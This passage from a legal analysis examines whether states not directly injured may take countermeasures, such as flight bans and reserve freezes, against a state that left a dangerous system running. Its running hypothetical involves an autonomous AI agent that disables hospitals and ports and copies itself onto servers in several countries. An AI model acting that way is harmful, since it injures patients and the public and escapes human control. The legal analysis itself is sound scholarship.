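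Colombia banned coal exports to Israel in August 2024, despite a free trade agreement between them that had been in force for four years. It linked the ban to Israel's compliance with the ICJ's interim orders in the genocide case. The ban is a particularly useful example for T because Colombia had suffered no injury, probably needed an excuse or an exception, and named legal obligations that Israel could meet to end the ban.

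Restrictions on arms are much weaker evidence. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel in September 2024 because of the risk that Israel would use the equipment to violate humanitarian law. Spain wrote an arms embargo into law a year later. No general rule obliges a state to sell weapons, and the Arms Trade Treaty sometimes forbids its parties to sell them. Both governments were therefore either free or obliged to restrict sales, and neither needed to justify its restrictions as countermeasures.

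The same explanation covers much of what twelve states promised in Bogotá in July 2025. The states, which included Colombia, Cuba, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, undertook to block arms transfers to Israel and to keep ships carrying such arms out of their ports. The ICJ had said a year earlier that states must not help to maintain Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied territory, so a government that refuses to ship ammunition can say it is following that instruction.

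Several of these governments had opposed or distrusted similar measures elsewhere. In 2000, Cuba had asked the Commission to delete the draft article on countermeasures by non-injured states, and Bolivia, another of the twelve, had urged caution over sanctions on Russia. T can argue that governments on both sides of the political divide respond when they care enough about the duty. H can answer that the practice is still selective and that most of the Bogotá measures were lawful anyway.

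In September 2025 the European Commission proposed suspending trade concessions to Israel under the EU-Israel association agreement, which makes respect for human rights an essential element. The proposal did not win enough support among member states that autumn. If they had adopted it, the EU would have relied on the agreement itself and on the law of treaties, so even then it would not have needed a right to take countermeasures.

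| Measure | Duty it may breach | Main alternative explanation | Value to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace closures against Russia | Chicago Convention; air services agreements | The Convention's wartime clause | Moderate |
| Withdrawal of Russia's trade terms | World Trade Organization rules | Security exception | Very low |
| Freeze of Russia's reserves | Central bank immunity, if it binds governments; other treaties | Retorsion | Low to moderate |
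| Use of profits on the reserves | Russia's property rights, if the profits are Russian | The profits belong to Euroclear | Very low |
| Malaysia's port ban | Possibly rules against discrimination | Retorsion | Very low |
| Turkey's trade ban | Free trade agreement; World Trade Organization rules | Security exception | Moderate |
| Colombia's coal ban | Free trade agreement; World Trade Organization rules | Security exception | Moderate |
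| Limits on arms sales to Israel | Usually none | Retorsion or the state's own duties | None |

The Turkish and Colombian bans partly answer the criticism that only Western states take such measures. The practice remains ambiguous, though, because both bans may fall under the same exception as the Western tariffs on Russia. T also has no finding about H from a court or UN body, whereas the responding states had such findings in both episodes. The General Assembly voted on the invasion of Ukraine within a week, and the ICJ had ruled on Israel's conduct by the time Colombia banned coal exports.

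## Weighing what governments say the law is

Governments rarely explain the legal basis of their sanctions, so T's lawyer also has to look at what they say about the law in general. Since 2019, most of the relevant statements have appeared in national papers on how international law applies to cyberspace. These papers fit T's case because H's agent attacked hospitals and ports through computer networks.

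Few of the papers address T's question. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, found that only ten of 33 national positions discuss countermeasures by non-injured states.

### Acting for everyone, or acting for the victim

The statements concern two possible rights that are easy to confuse. One would let T respond because H broke a duty owed to all states, and the other because A asked for help, whatever duty H had broken. The second would be very useful to T, because T would no longer have to show that H owed its duty to all states, which is the weakest part of T's case.

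Schack argues in *Collective Countermeasures Upon Request* that the recent statements are about help at the victim's request, and that the case for a right to give such help is stronger than the case for a general right. That description of the statements fits New Zealand's well but Ireland's less well, because Ireland's conclusion does not mention a request.

Jackson and Paddeu call measures of this kind "proxy countermeasures" and find no basis for them in current law. The main difficulty, explained in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024), is that a countermeasure excuses only what the injured state does to the wrongdoer. A may suspend its own obligations to H, but it cannot release T from T's separate air services treaty with H. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts also thought that only an injured state may take countermeasures.

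The objection is convincing, so T should treat a request from A as support for its claim and not as the source of a right.

### The governments in favour

Delerue (2025), in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, studies the debate that followed a May 2019 speech by Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid. Kaljulaid said Estonia was "furthering the position" that uninjured states may also take countermeasures to help the victim of a malicious cyber operation, where diplomacy is not enough and the law does not allow force.

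A government that is "furthering" a position may be promoting a new rule rather than describing an existing one. The CCDCOE, a cyber defence research centre linked to NATO, reads Estonia's speech as a call to develop the law. In 2021 Estonia wrote more directly that countermeasures could be "either individual or collective".

Poland went further in 2022. It concluded that customary law had evolved over the previous two decades, so that a state may also take countermeasures "in pursuit of general interest", particularly in response to breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression. Ireland took a similar view in July 2023, but only for "limited circumstances", and its main example was also breaches of peremptory norms.

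Costa Rica took the broadest position the same month. It would allow third states to act either when the wrongdoer has broken a duty owed to all states or when the injured state asks. It also says that states may respond to a cyber operation with non-cyber measures, which would include grounding H's airlines.

Costa Rica had recently suffered harm similar to A's and B's. From April to June 2022, Dias writes, criminals attacked its government with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Tax and customs systems stopped working, and doctors could not open patients' records. The attackers, two groups based in Russia, demanded $25 million. Costa Rica refused to pay and sought technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain.

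If no state directed the groups, any claim would have had to rest on a state's failure to stop them, as the claim against H does. Small states with little cyber capacity have an obvious interest in being able to call on allies.

Austria's 2024 paper is less useful to T than it first appears. According to the text on the CCDCOE's website, Austria accepts collective countermeasures against a state that breaches a duty owed to all states, for example through aggression or genocide, especially if the injured state has asked for help. But H would quote Austria's statement that cyber activities "would rarely breach such an obligation". Austria gives as an exception a state's online campaign inciting violence against an ethnic or religious group in order to destroy that group.

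Italy and the Netherlands have also expressed support, outside the cyber papers. Italy did so in comments published in 2022 on the International Law Commission's work on peremptory norms. The Netherlands expressed doubts in the same round, but in April 2024 its government endorsed advice from its committee on international law that the Netherlands may take third-state countermeasures in response to serious breaches. The Dutch position appears to have changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

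Delerue counts six governments whose cyber statements unequivocally support some form of countermeasure by a non-injured state: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Italy and the Netherlands bring the total to eight. Colombia's support is notable because it had opposed the idea in 2001.

### The governments against

France is the clearest opponent of countermeasures by non-injured states. Its armed forces ministry wrote in September 2019 that "collective counter-measures are not authorised", so France could not take countermeasures in response to an infringement of another state's rights. France's 2023 manual on military operations also rejects collective countermeasures, and it doesn't distinguish duties owed to one state from duties owed to all states. Without the manual, T could have argued that the 2019 statement covered only duties owed to one state, because a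 breach of a duty owed to all states infringes France's legal interests too. France had been more open to collective countermeasures in 2000 and 2001, so governments have changed their minds in both directions.

Canada said in April 2022 that it did not "to date" see enough practice or *opinio juris* to permit "collective cyber countermeasures". The words "to date" leave room for the law to change. It is also unclear whether Canada was rejecting all third-state countermeasures or only those carried out through computers. If it meant only those carried out through computers, its statement would not apply to T's flight ban. Canada does accept that other states may give an injured state technical or legal help on request.

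Canadian legislation is in some tension with Canada's statement about international law. The Special Economic Measures Act allows the government to confiscate property in Canada, including a foreign state's property, after a grave breach of international law. Menno Kamminga cites the Act in support of third-state countermeasures. But having this power in domestic law does not show that Canada thinks international law allows every use of it, and the statement is better evidence of Canada's view.

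### The undecided

New Zealand said in December 2020 that it was "open to the proposition" that victim states may, in limited circumstances, ask other states to help them apply proportionate countermeasures. *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* (Schmitt and Watts, 2021) describes this position as cautious and non-committal. T can cite New Zealand's statement to show that the idea is respectable, but not as a statement that the right exists.

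The United Kingdom's position was even less definite. In May 2022 its attorney general, Suella Braverman, said states could consider how the law "accommodates, or could accommodate" a victim state's call for a collective response, which leaves open whether non-injured states may take countermeasures.

In July 2023, Denmark came closer to supporting the right. It wrote that practice did not seem to have fully settled the question, but that there "may be instances" in which a victim could ask others to respond. Denmark was referring to breaches of duties owed to the international community as a whole, so its position combines both possible grounds for action.

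China's position is hard to classify. It suggested in 2007 that any future treaty on state responsibility should leave out Article 54, and in 2016 it referred to disagreement about measures by non-injured states. Jackson and Paddeu list it among the opponents.

On cyber countermeasures in general, China strongly opposed a UN expert group's attempt to introduce them in 2017, but Chen and colleagues report that it no longer opposes them and now usually stays silent. They suggest that China may itself need the law of countermeasures to justify some steps in its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, such as freezing property. Because the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law responds to sanctions on China, that need would give China a reason to accept countermeasures by injured states, but not by other states.

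| Government | Date | Position | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2019, 2021 | In favour | Support for the victim of a malicious cyber operation |
| Poland | 2022 | In favour | The general interest, particularly peremptory norms |
| Italy | 2022 | In favour | Stated in comments on peremptory norms |
| Ireland | 2023 | In favour | Limited circumstances, particularly peremptory norms |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | In favour | Duties owed to all states, or the victim's request |
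| Austria | 2024 | In favour | Duties owed to all states, which cyber activities rarely breach |
| Netherlands | 2024 | In favour | Serious breaches |
| Colombia | By 2025 | In favour | Some form of countermeasure by non-injured states |
| Denmark | 2023 | Leaning in favour | Duties owed to all states, at the victim's request |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Open to the idea | The victim's request, in limited circumstances |
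| United Kingdom | 2022 | Undecided | The victim's request |
| Russia; Algeria | 2019; 2022 | Doubtful | The general question |
| China | 2007, 2016 | Doubtful or opposed | The general question |
| France | 2019, 2023 | Against | All collective countermeasures |
| Canada | 2022 | Against for now | "Collective cyber countermeasures" |

T has less support than the "in favour" rows suggest. Poland and Ireland emphasize peremptory norms, and the Netherlands requires a serious breach. H's negligence would probably not qualify. Of these positions, only Costa Rica's clearly covers T's case without requiring T to prove that H owed its duty to all states. Estonia's may too, if it extends to a host that failed to stop an operation by a private system.

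### What the EU and the United States have said about Russia

The EU has come close to claiming the right. In 2022 its diplomatic service concluded in a research paper that international law permits non-injured states to take countermeasures, and that the EU's sanctions on Russia qualify. In January 2023 the Council of the EU added a paragraph to its decision renewing the sanctions, stating that maintaining them is appropriate as long as Russia continues to violate the ban on force, "a peremptory rule of international law". The paragraph does not use the word "countermeasure", but Dias thinks it implies some acceptance of the paper's view.

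An Italian regional court was more explicit in 2022, holding that the EU's measures were legally "real countermeasures". Decisions of national courts can be evidence of *opinio juris*, though those of a regional court carry less weight than a government statement. T can use this material to argue that European institutions link their sanctions to a breach of a duty owed to all states. H can reply that France, an EU member, denies that non-injured states have a right to take countermeasures.

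When the United States suspended a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in November 2023, it said that "lawful countermeasures and other actions" had failed to make Russia comply with the treaty and reverse its invasion of Ukraine. This statement gives T little support, because the United States was a party to the treaty and could have been responding as an injured state. It also justified the suspension itself on another ground, a fundamental change of circumstances.

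### The votes on unilateral coercive measures

The UN General Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for economic pressure without Security Council authority. In June 2025 it voted 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to mark 4 December each year as an international day against them. Developing countries cast most of the votes for such resolutions, while the United States and EU members usually vote against them.

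A government can vote for one of these resolutions and still believe that a valid countermeasure is lawful, because the resolutions generally object to measures that are contrary to international law. H will therefore go too far when it presents the 116 votes as 116 denials of T's right. Some supporters also use economic pressure themselves. But the votes do make it harder for T to claim that other states have accepted Western sanctions by staying silent. Many have objected for years, even if they seldom say which legal rule a particular sanction breaks.

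The sanctioning states' replies do not help T much either. In 2021 the United States told the Assembly's human rights committee that the text challenged "the sovereign right of States to determine their economic relations". The United States also called sanctions a legitimate means of pursuing foreign policy. The EU, explaining an earlier abstention, said that its restrictive measures fully complied with its international obligations. Neither claimed that another state's breach of a duty owed to all states entitled it to suspend its own obligations.

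Governments have good reasons for not claiming that their sanctions are countermeasures. A government that pleads a countermeasure accepts that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful, and it then has to prove that the target acted unlawfully and meet all the ordinary conditions for countermeasures. It needs no such excuse if it is exercising a sovereign right to stop trading. Sanctions are also much easier to manage as foreign policy, because a government can tighten or relax them for its own reasons.

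A government also has to consider who else could use the right. If the United States is allowed to break a treaty with Russia over Ukraine, other governments may try to break treaties with the United States over American conduct. Dias adds that states sometimes avoid giving a legal basis so that they can choose their arguments if they are sued.

When governments have to defend their sanctions in court, they tend to rely on narrower legal grounds. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ for breaching a 1955 friendship treaty through sanctions, and the United States invoked the treaty's security exception. When Venezuela challenged EU sanctions before the EU's General Court, the court treated the sanctions as part of the EU's own foreign policy and did not decide whether they were countermeasures.

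### Can conduct prove belief?

Very few governments have said that a right to third-state countermeasures exists, so the case for it depends on whether a lawyer may infer their belief from what they do. Christian Tams assumes that states act on a legal conviction unless something specific suggests otherwise. Dawidowicz thinks that only such a right can explain the practice, and adds that the practice is regular and that governments have not said they thought it unlawful. A government can choose sanctions for political reasons and still believe that the law allows them.

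Dawidowicz also points out that the rule is a permission, so a state that claims to be free to act need not feel obliged to act, and may see no need to announce its freedom. This is a reasonable point about motive, but it leaves out the target state, H, which loses its right to have T perform the treaty if T has a right to suspend it. Dias argues that where the evidence is inconclusive, nobody should presume support for a new rule that encroaches on other states' rights.

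Critics of the inference rely first on the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, which require separate proof of practice and legal belief (*opinio juris*). A lawyer who uses the same flight ban to prove both has counted it twice, and the requirement of belief adds nothing. This matters most when the conduct is ambiguous. Maurice Mendelson, a British scholar who doubted that *opinio juris* was generally needed, accepted that it was useful in such cases.

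The critics' best judicial authority is a part of the ICJ's 1986 Nicaragua judgment separate from its discussion of third states. The Court considered whether states had acquired a right to intervene in support of an opposition with a seemingly worthy cause. It found that the intervening governments had not claimed such a right, and that the United States had justified its own conduct as policy. The Court would not attribute to governments legal views they had not put forward themselves. A court could respond the same way to statements that sanctions are a tool of foreign policy.

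The critics also cite the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf judgment. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had accepted, through its conduct, a treaty rule on dividing the seabed. The Court asked why West Germany had not simply ratified the treaty if it had really meant to accept the rule. A similar question arises about the United States and Britain, since both had taken measures of this kind but neither supported the draft article that would have recognized the right to take them.

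The comparison is imperfect because Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to impose an obligation on Germany, while T is claiming a freedom. A government might also accept a right but dislike the draft that contained it. Still, in the more than twenty years since then, neither the United States nor Britain has clearly said that the right exists.

### What Nicaragua v. Colombia changes

The ICJ has sometimes inferred states' legal beliefs from their conduct, most recently in its 2023 judgment in Nicaragua v. Colombia. Nicaragua claimed an area of seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its own coast but within 200 miles of Colombia's. The Court found that states claiming seabed more than 200 miles from their own coasts had generally refrained from claiming any within 200 miles of another state's coast. It treated this restraint as evidence of *opinio juris*, even though states might have had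 partly non-legal reasons for it.

The judgment makes it hard to argue that every customary rule needs its own set of official statements. It also supports Dawidowicz's point that mixed motives do not prevent a practice from becoming law.

But the Court drew the inference because the practice was widespread, uniform and long-standing. The practice on sanctions is fairly old, but it is neither widespread nor uniform. Western states dominate it, and they respond to some grave breaches and not to others. The context was also clearer in the seabed case, because governments were submitting claims about their legal entitlements. A government that freezes a bank account may think that no duty forbids it.

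T would also have to be careful in citing the judgment, because H could apply the same reasoning to governments' restraint over Russia's central bank reserves. If mixed motives are no obstacle, that restraint could count as evidence against confiscation even if governments also feared retaliation. H would still struggle to show that the restraint was widespread, since only a few governments hold large amounts of Russian money.

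These cases are better read as allowing a court to infer belief when the conduct leaves little doubt about it. Dias suggests that a government probably regards its latest measure as a countermeasure if it identifies an earlier breach, demands that the wrongdoer comply and has justified similar measures as countermeasures before. A government that thinks a freeze breaks no rule does not believe it is taking a countermeasure, even if it is wrong about the rule. This test would allow T to use some of the practice but would exclude many of the asset freezes.

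### One record, three answers

The value of Portugal's 2022 ban on Russian aircraft as legal evidence depends on the method used to assess it. The ban probably breached the Chicago Convention and was a response to aggression, but Portugal did not justify it as a countermeasure. Under Tams and Dawidowicz's approach, Portugal's conduct is evidence that it believed it had the right to impose the ban. If belief needs separate proof, the ban is evidence only of what Portugal did. A lawyer with a more flexible view would also consider what the EU and other governments said about the sanctions, and would find evidence on both sides.

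| Method | What an unexplained sanction proves | Does custom allow third-state countermeasures? |
|---|---|---|
| Infer belief from conduct | Both practice and belief, if it broke a duty | Yes, after grave breaches |
| Require separate proof of belief | Practice at most | No |
| Weigh conduct and statements together | Practice, and sometimes belief | Not yet, or uncertain |

Scholars who have examined the recent statements mostly do not conclude that non-injured states have a right to take countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu apply the requirements for customary law flexibly and still conclude that "the best that can be said is that the law remains uncertain". Schmitt and Watts also consider the matter unsettled and see no clear obstacle to either view. Dias finds too little evidence of a right but thinks the law is moving toward one, led by some EU members. The Chinese and European experts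 in Chen and colleagues' report, who disagree about much else, both think it sounder to assume that non-injured states are not yet entitled to take countermeasures.

The most convincing answer is "not yet". Eight supporters are a small share of the UN's 193 members, and six of the eight are European. But their number has grown from almost nothing since 2019, so an account of the law as it stood in 2001 is out of date. T needs an excuse for breaking its treaty, and an uncertain rule is little better for that purpose than no rule.

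Governments could strengthen T's case without negotiating a treaty. If fifty of them, from every region, published statements like Costa Rica's and then cited those statements when suspending treaties, a future T would have evidence of both practice and belief. At least some of the statements would have to go beyond aggression and say that the right also applies when a state knowingly leaves a dangerous system running.

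## Choosing a measure and preparing to defend it

Customary international law does not clearly give T a right to break its treaties with H, so T should start with measures that need no such right. Its options, in order of increasing legal risk, are retorsion, invoking a treaty exception, helping with an injured state's countermeasures, and taking a countermeasure of its own. T can combine these options, but it should take its own countermeasure only when the others have failed or would clearly take too long.

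### Retorsion and lawful exits

T can recall its ambassador, end voluntary aid and refuse visas to H's officials. It can stop its ministries from buying H's AI products, unless it has joined an agreement that opens public purchasing to H's firms. A ban on exporting advanced chips to H is riskier, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally prohibit export bans between members.

T can also leave a treaty under its own terms. If the air services treaty has the usual termination clause, T can give notice today and end the flights in twelve months without breaching anything. Twelve months is far too long when an agent is spreading, but the notice puts some pressure on H from the first day, and the two governments can agree to cancel the notice if H acts.

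Article 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, offers a much faster option. A member may suspend telecommunication services with particular countries if it immediately notifies the other members through the secretary-general. T could use this to block traffic from the data centre where H's agent runs, after checking what it has promised H's companies in agreements on trade in services. The block would protect T's networks but would not affect the agent's copies on servers in other countries.

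### Security exceptions

If a treaty's security exception applies, T has not broken the treaty, so it does not have to prove that H did anything wrong or owed its duty to all states. However, an exception covers only the treaty that contains it, and an air services treaty may well have none.

In the 2019 case that Russia won against Ukraine under GATT's security exception, the WTO panel left the choice of measures largely to the member invoking it. But the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, and it required a plausible link between the emergency and the measure.

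Saudi Arabia partly failed that test in 2020, in a case that grew out of the Qatar blockade. It had prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted a company that pirated the broadcaster's programmes. The panel accepted the security defence for the first measure, since Saudi Arabia was cutting off contact with Qataris. It rejected the defence for the second because the failure to prosecute had no connection with security.

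In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because it found no emergency in international relations. Another panel, in a dispute over labels on goods from Hong Kong, looked for a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

An agent that has shut down hospitals in two countries and is still spreading could meet that standard, although H would point out that its relations with T were normal until T acted. T's case would be strongest for a ban on H's AI products, which has an obvious link to the danger, while a ban on unrelated goods such as cheese would be much harder to explain.

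T can also cite the Rosneft case of 2017 to argue, by analogy, that attacks on its neighbours threaten its own security. The security clause in the EU's partnership agreement with Russia allowed measures in time of war or of serious tension that threatened war. The EU's highest court held that the war did not have to affect the EU's own territory, and that events in Ukraine could justify measures to protect the EU's security. But this was an EU court reviewing the EU's own sanctions, and the clause required war or a threat of war, neither of which T faces.

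### Helping an injured state

A and B have a clear right to take countermeasures, and T may be able to help them. Jackson and Paddeu distinguish five ways states can collaborate. The table applies them to T, assuming that T has no right of its own.

| Form | Example | May T do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent but coordinated action | A and T each suspend H's landing rights | No |
| Secondment | T lends A a cyber unit that A alone commands | Yes |
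| Joint conduct | A and T run a single operation against H's servers | No |
| Assistance | T gives A technical or legal help with A's own measure | Arguably |
| Proxy countermeasure | T freezes H's reserves at A's request | No |

The answers differ because A's excuse covers only A's conduct. A joint operation counts in full as the conduct of both states, so A's excuse does not protect T.

Secondment avoids the problem because Article 6 of the ILC Articles attributes the borrowed unit's acts to A alone. When judges of Britain's Privy Council sit as Jamaica's final court of appeal, for instance, their decisions are Jamaica's conduct. But A must have exclusive direction and control of the unit. If T's engineers take instructions from their own ministry every evening, they are probably still acting for T. Jackson and Paddeu doubt that a target state would accept the rule in a hostile setting,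 especially if a powerful state had lent the unit.

Assistance is more practical. Under Article 16, T is responsible if it knowingly helps A commit a wrongful act that would also be wrongful for T. If A's countermeasure is lawful, there seems to be no wrongful act for T to assist.

Jackson and Paddeu find this plausible but raise an objection from criminal law theory. Suppose a mother diverts a runaway train from her daughter and kills two other children. The law might excuse her because of her bond with her daughter, but that would not mean a stranger may help her. Countermeasures may be similar, since international law merely tolerates them and the right to take them depends on the state's relation to the injury.

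The simpler view is more convincing because Article 16 makes T's responsibility depend on a wrong by A. Dias also concludes that states may assist an injured state's countermeasures if the help breaks no other rule. T should still take three precautions:

- It should review A's legal reasoning, because T may share responsibility if A's measure turns out to be disproportionate.
- It should not give A anything that it has promised H to keep secret. If T learned about weaknesses in H's networks through a defence treaty, passing the information to A would break that treaty even if A never used it.
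- It should keep its role limited. Explaining a software flaw to A is assistance, but if T's staff hold open a connection while A's staff shut down the servers, T has probably joined the operation.

A's most direct countermeasure would be to disable the servers that run the agent, which Dias gives as an example of a possible response to ransomware. A could do this to servers in H, provided the operation did not amount to a use of force. It could not do the same in state C just because the agent had copied itself there. Chen and colleagues explain that A would first have to show that C had committed a wrong of its own, such as knowingly leaving the copies running. Otherwise A would need C's consent.

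Jackson and Paddeu reject the comparison that supporters of proxy countermeasures draw with collective self-defence. They argue that every state already has a legal interest in the ban on force, so the victim's request limits a right its allies already have rather than creating one.

T owes H a duty under international law that a private company generally does not. This weakens another argument supporters might make, that A should be able to ask T to break into H's servers because it could hire a company to do so.

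### Extra conditions for acting alone

If T takes its own countermeasure, it must meet the ordinary conditions for countermeasures. Lawyers and governments have proposed four further conditions for non-injured states. None is settled law, because the right of non-injured states to take countermeasures is itself unsettled, but a measure that meets all four is easier to defend.

The condition that a breach be grave and widely acknowledged comes from the Institut de Droit International's 2005 resolution, *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law*. When a state commits "a widely acknowledged grave breach" of an obligation *erga omnes*, Article 5 entitles every state to which the wrongdoer owes the obligation to take non-forcible countermeasures, under conditions analogous to those for a specially affected state.

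T can cite Article 5 as expert support, but H will question whether 30 days of inaction was a grave breach. The preamble's examples are the bans on aggression and genocide, and obligations concerning basic human rights, self-determination and the environment of common spaces. T's case is closest to the last of these, but only by analogy.

Crawford's similar test of a "gross and well-attested breach" reflected a worry that a state might unfairly suffer countermeasures while its responsibility was only alleged. Dawidowicz replies that the law does not require a breach to be widely acknowledged. Each state may demand on its own that a breach stop, so it should not have to wait for others before enforcing that demand.

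The reply is logical if the right exists, but T is trying to persuade others that it does, so it should still seek acknowledgment. It could ask engineers from several countries, including some that are not its allies, to publish a joint finding on where the agent ran and what H knew. A General Assembly resolution adopting the finding would be even better. UN bodies and regional organizations had repeatedly acknowledged Syria's violations before most of the measures against it were taken.

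**The injured state's request or consent.** The International Law Commission's 2000 draft required a request from an injured state, except after the most serious breaches. Crawford wanted to stop outsiders from interfering when the main parties preferred to settle by other means. T should therefore hold back if A is close to an agreement with H. If A asks for help and B objects, T could still act for A under the draft, but it should not make demands on B's behalf. The Institute of International Law did not include the request requirement in its Article 5.

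**Coordination among the responding states.** The 2000 draft required states to cooperate mainly to keep the measures proportionate. Dawidowicz notes that the Commission considered it "open to question" whether general international law imposes a duty to cooperate against serious breaches. The practical reasons for coordinating are stronger. Asada asks whether one non-injured state may claim compensation after another has asked only for an end to the breach and restitution. The responding states should agree on a single list of demands, because if twelve states send H twelve lists, H cannot tell what would end the measures.

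Some governments preferred UN control, including Cameroon, which feared that countermeasures would marginalize the Security Council. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, Crawford's predecessor on the project, proposed requiring a finding by the General Assembly or the Council, and then a ruling from the ICJ, before any non-injured state could act. The Commission and governments rejected this as inconsistent with the UN Charter, and it would have been far too slow for responding to an AI agent.

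Dawidowicz notes that states took measures against Argentina, Iraq, Burundi and Yugoslavia while the Council was dealing with those crises. T should report the case to the Council and obey any binding decision. If a veto blocks a decision, T does not have to stop its measures.

### When no state is injured yet

If researchers find the agent copying itself through H's networks before it has reached any hospital, T cannot take countermeasures against the attack it expects. Chen and colleagues agree that even an imminent wrong does not justify them, because a countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already happened.

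T would have to rely on H's failure to assess the risk or notify exposed states, and prove that H owed those duties to all states. No court has accepted either point for AI, so the case would be very weak.

If no state had been injured, none could ask T to act as an injured state, so T would have to rely on the part of the 2000 draft that covered only serious breaches of essential obligations. T could demand that H contain the agent, but there would be no damage to repair. Even a modest freeze might be disproportionate, because there would be no injury to weigh it against.

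Once attacks begin, an injured state does not always have to wait for each new one before responding. Dias suggests that a series of closely connected cyber operations may form a single continuing wrong. If the agent has disabled one of A's ports and is attacking the others one by one, A can respond to H's continuing failure to act.

In an extreme emergency, T might plead necessity, which does not require a wrongful act by H. T would have to show that its measure was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously impair an essential interest of H. Disabling the agent's servers might qualify if nothing else could stop the agent in time. Freezing H's reserves would not qualify, because a freeze would not itself stop the agent.

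### Does $6 billion answer a $2 billion loss?

If T and the eleven other states each freeze $500 million of H's reserves, each freeze equals a quarter of the $2 billion in damage, but together they total $6 billion, three times the damage.

The argument for judging each freeze alone is that each state is responsible for its own conduct. T does not control the others, and it would be odd if its lawful freeze became unlawful because a thirteenth state joined in. A fixed ceiling of $2 billion would also favor the states that act first, since the first four would use it up and the fifth would break the law.

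But assessing each state's countermeasures separately puts no limit on their total. A hundred states could together freeze $50 billion, and each could call its own share modest. Non-injured states also act for the same victims over the same losses, so each would count A and B's $2 billion again.

No court has settled the question. The best answer is to hold each state responsible for its own measure but take account of the other measures it knew about when it acted. Courts assess proportionality in light of the state's circumstances at the time, as Dias explains, and other states' freezes are part of those circumstances. If the twelve planned their freezes together, each should be ready to defend the full $6 billion, plus anything A and B have done themselves.

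That total may still be lawful, because proportionality under Article 51 is not a matter of simple arithmetic. H still owns the frozen $6 billion, so if it can borrow a replacement at 5 percent, the freeze costs it about $300 million a year. But if H has only $7 billion in reserves, the freeze ties up 86 percent of them and could cause a currency crisis. If H has $600 billion, the freeze ties up 1 percent.

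Under Article 51, whether a countermeasure is proportionate depends on the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question as well as the financial loss. In the 1978 dispute over Pan Am's flights, the tribunal considered the importance of the principle at stake along with the airlines' losses. T can therefore rely on the danger to patients, the 30 days in which H did nothing, and the fact that the agent is still spreading.

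Future danger should count only if T has evidence that H's breach created it. Otherwise T could justify a measure of almost any size with a number that nobody can check. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an AI killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. T should rely on what engineers have seen the agent do, such as entering the control system of a power station.

Governments disagree about whether a state may also consider how much pressure it needs. The United States, Ireland and Japan have treated the aim of inducing compliance as part of proportionality. On their view, a freeze larger than the injury might be lawful if nothing smaller would induce H to comply. The Commission treated proportionality as a limit separate from that aim, and Dias defends this view because the alternative could legitimize excessive measures. T should plan for the stricter rule, under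 which H's refusal to comply does not by itself justify a larger freeze.

The twelve would be safer starting with a joint ceiling of $2 billion, or about $167 million each. They could raise it if H ignored them and the damage grew.

### Where H could challenge T

H could go to arbitration under the air services treaty, to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization or to a WTO panel, depending on the measure. It could go to the ICJ if both states have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. H's airlines and central bank could also sue in T's courts.

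Iran's case against the United States shows how quickly a court can intervene. Iran sued in July 2018, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement and begun to restore sanctions. In October the ICJ ordered the United States to remove obstacles to the export to Iran of medicines, medical devices, food, farm products, and the parts and services needed for safe civil aviation. T should exempt these goods and services from the start.

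The United States argued that the security exception in the two countries' friendship treaty took the dispute outside the Court's jurisdiction. In 2021 the Court held that the exception did not bar the case, but that the United States could argue it later as a defence.

In a related case in 2023, the Court found that the United States had not convincingly shown that an order blocking Iranian assets was necessary for its essential security. It also rejected an "unclean hands" defence based on Iran's alleged support for terrorism. But it had no jurisdiction over the claims about Iran's central bank, because the relevant parts of the treaty protected companies and the bank was not one.

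That last ruling might help T keep a dispute over H's reserves out of court, though it would not make the freeze lawful. Given the rest of the judgment, T should record its security reasons when it decides on a measure, and it cannot defend a treaty breach merely by showing that H has behaved badly.

The four states argued that closing their airspace to Qatar was a valid countermeasure, but no court or council ruled on that defence because the governments settled in January 2021. T could face a full hearing on the same defence, so it should prepare evidence of H's breach before it grounds any aircraft.

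### If T has no right to act

If a court finds that non-injured states have no right to take countermeasures, T will have committed an internationally wrongful act of its own, and its good faith will be no defence. T will have to let H's airlines land again, release the reserves and repair the damage.

H would then be an injured state and, unlike T, would have a clear right to take countermeasures. If the suspension cost H's airlines $4 million a week for 15 weeks, H could claim $60 million and suspend the landing rights of T's airlines until T paid. Each of the other eleven states would face a similar claim for its own measure.

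T's wrong would not excuse H's, so A and B could still demand that H stop the agent and pay for the damage. But H could talk about its grievance against T instead of the hospitals, and governments that had sympathized with T might stay out of the dispute.

The result is the same if the right exists but T was wrong about which country the agent ran in, even if every expert T consulted made the same mistake.

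### The notice to H

Chen and colleagues explain that T may combine the demand, notice and offer to negotiate that Article 52 requires, and does not have to name the measure. A sound notice would contain:

1. The facts, including the location of the servers, the date of the warning, the times of the attacks, and technical evidence that H can check.
2. The duty that H broke, and the reasons why H owed it to T as well as to A and B.
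3. The steps H must take, which are to disconnect the original system, hand over the information needed to find the copies, and compensate A and B.
4. A deadline for each step. Two days may be enough to disconnect a system, but compensation will take months.
5. An offer to negotiate, with the name of an official whom H can reach at any hour.
6. The legal basis for T's measures. T should first deny that they breach any obligation, then invoke any treaty exception, and only then plead a countermeasure under customary law. It should attach A's written request.
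7. The limits of the measures, including exemptions for food, medicine and aviation safety, and the conditions on which T will lift them.

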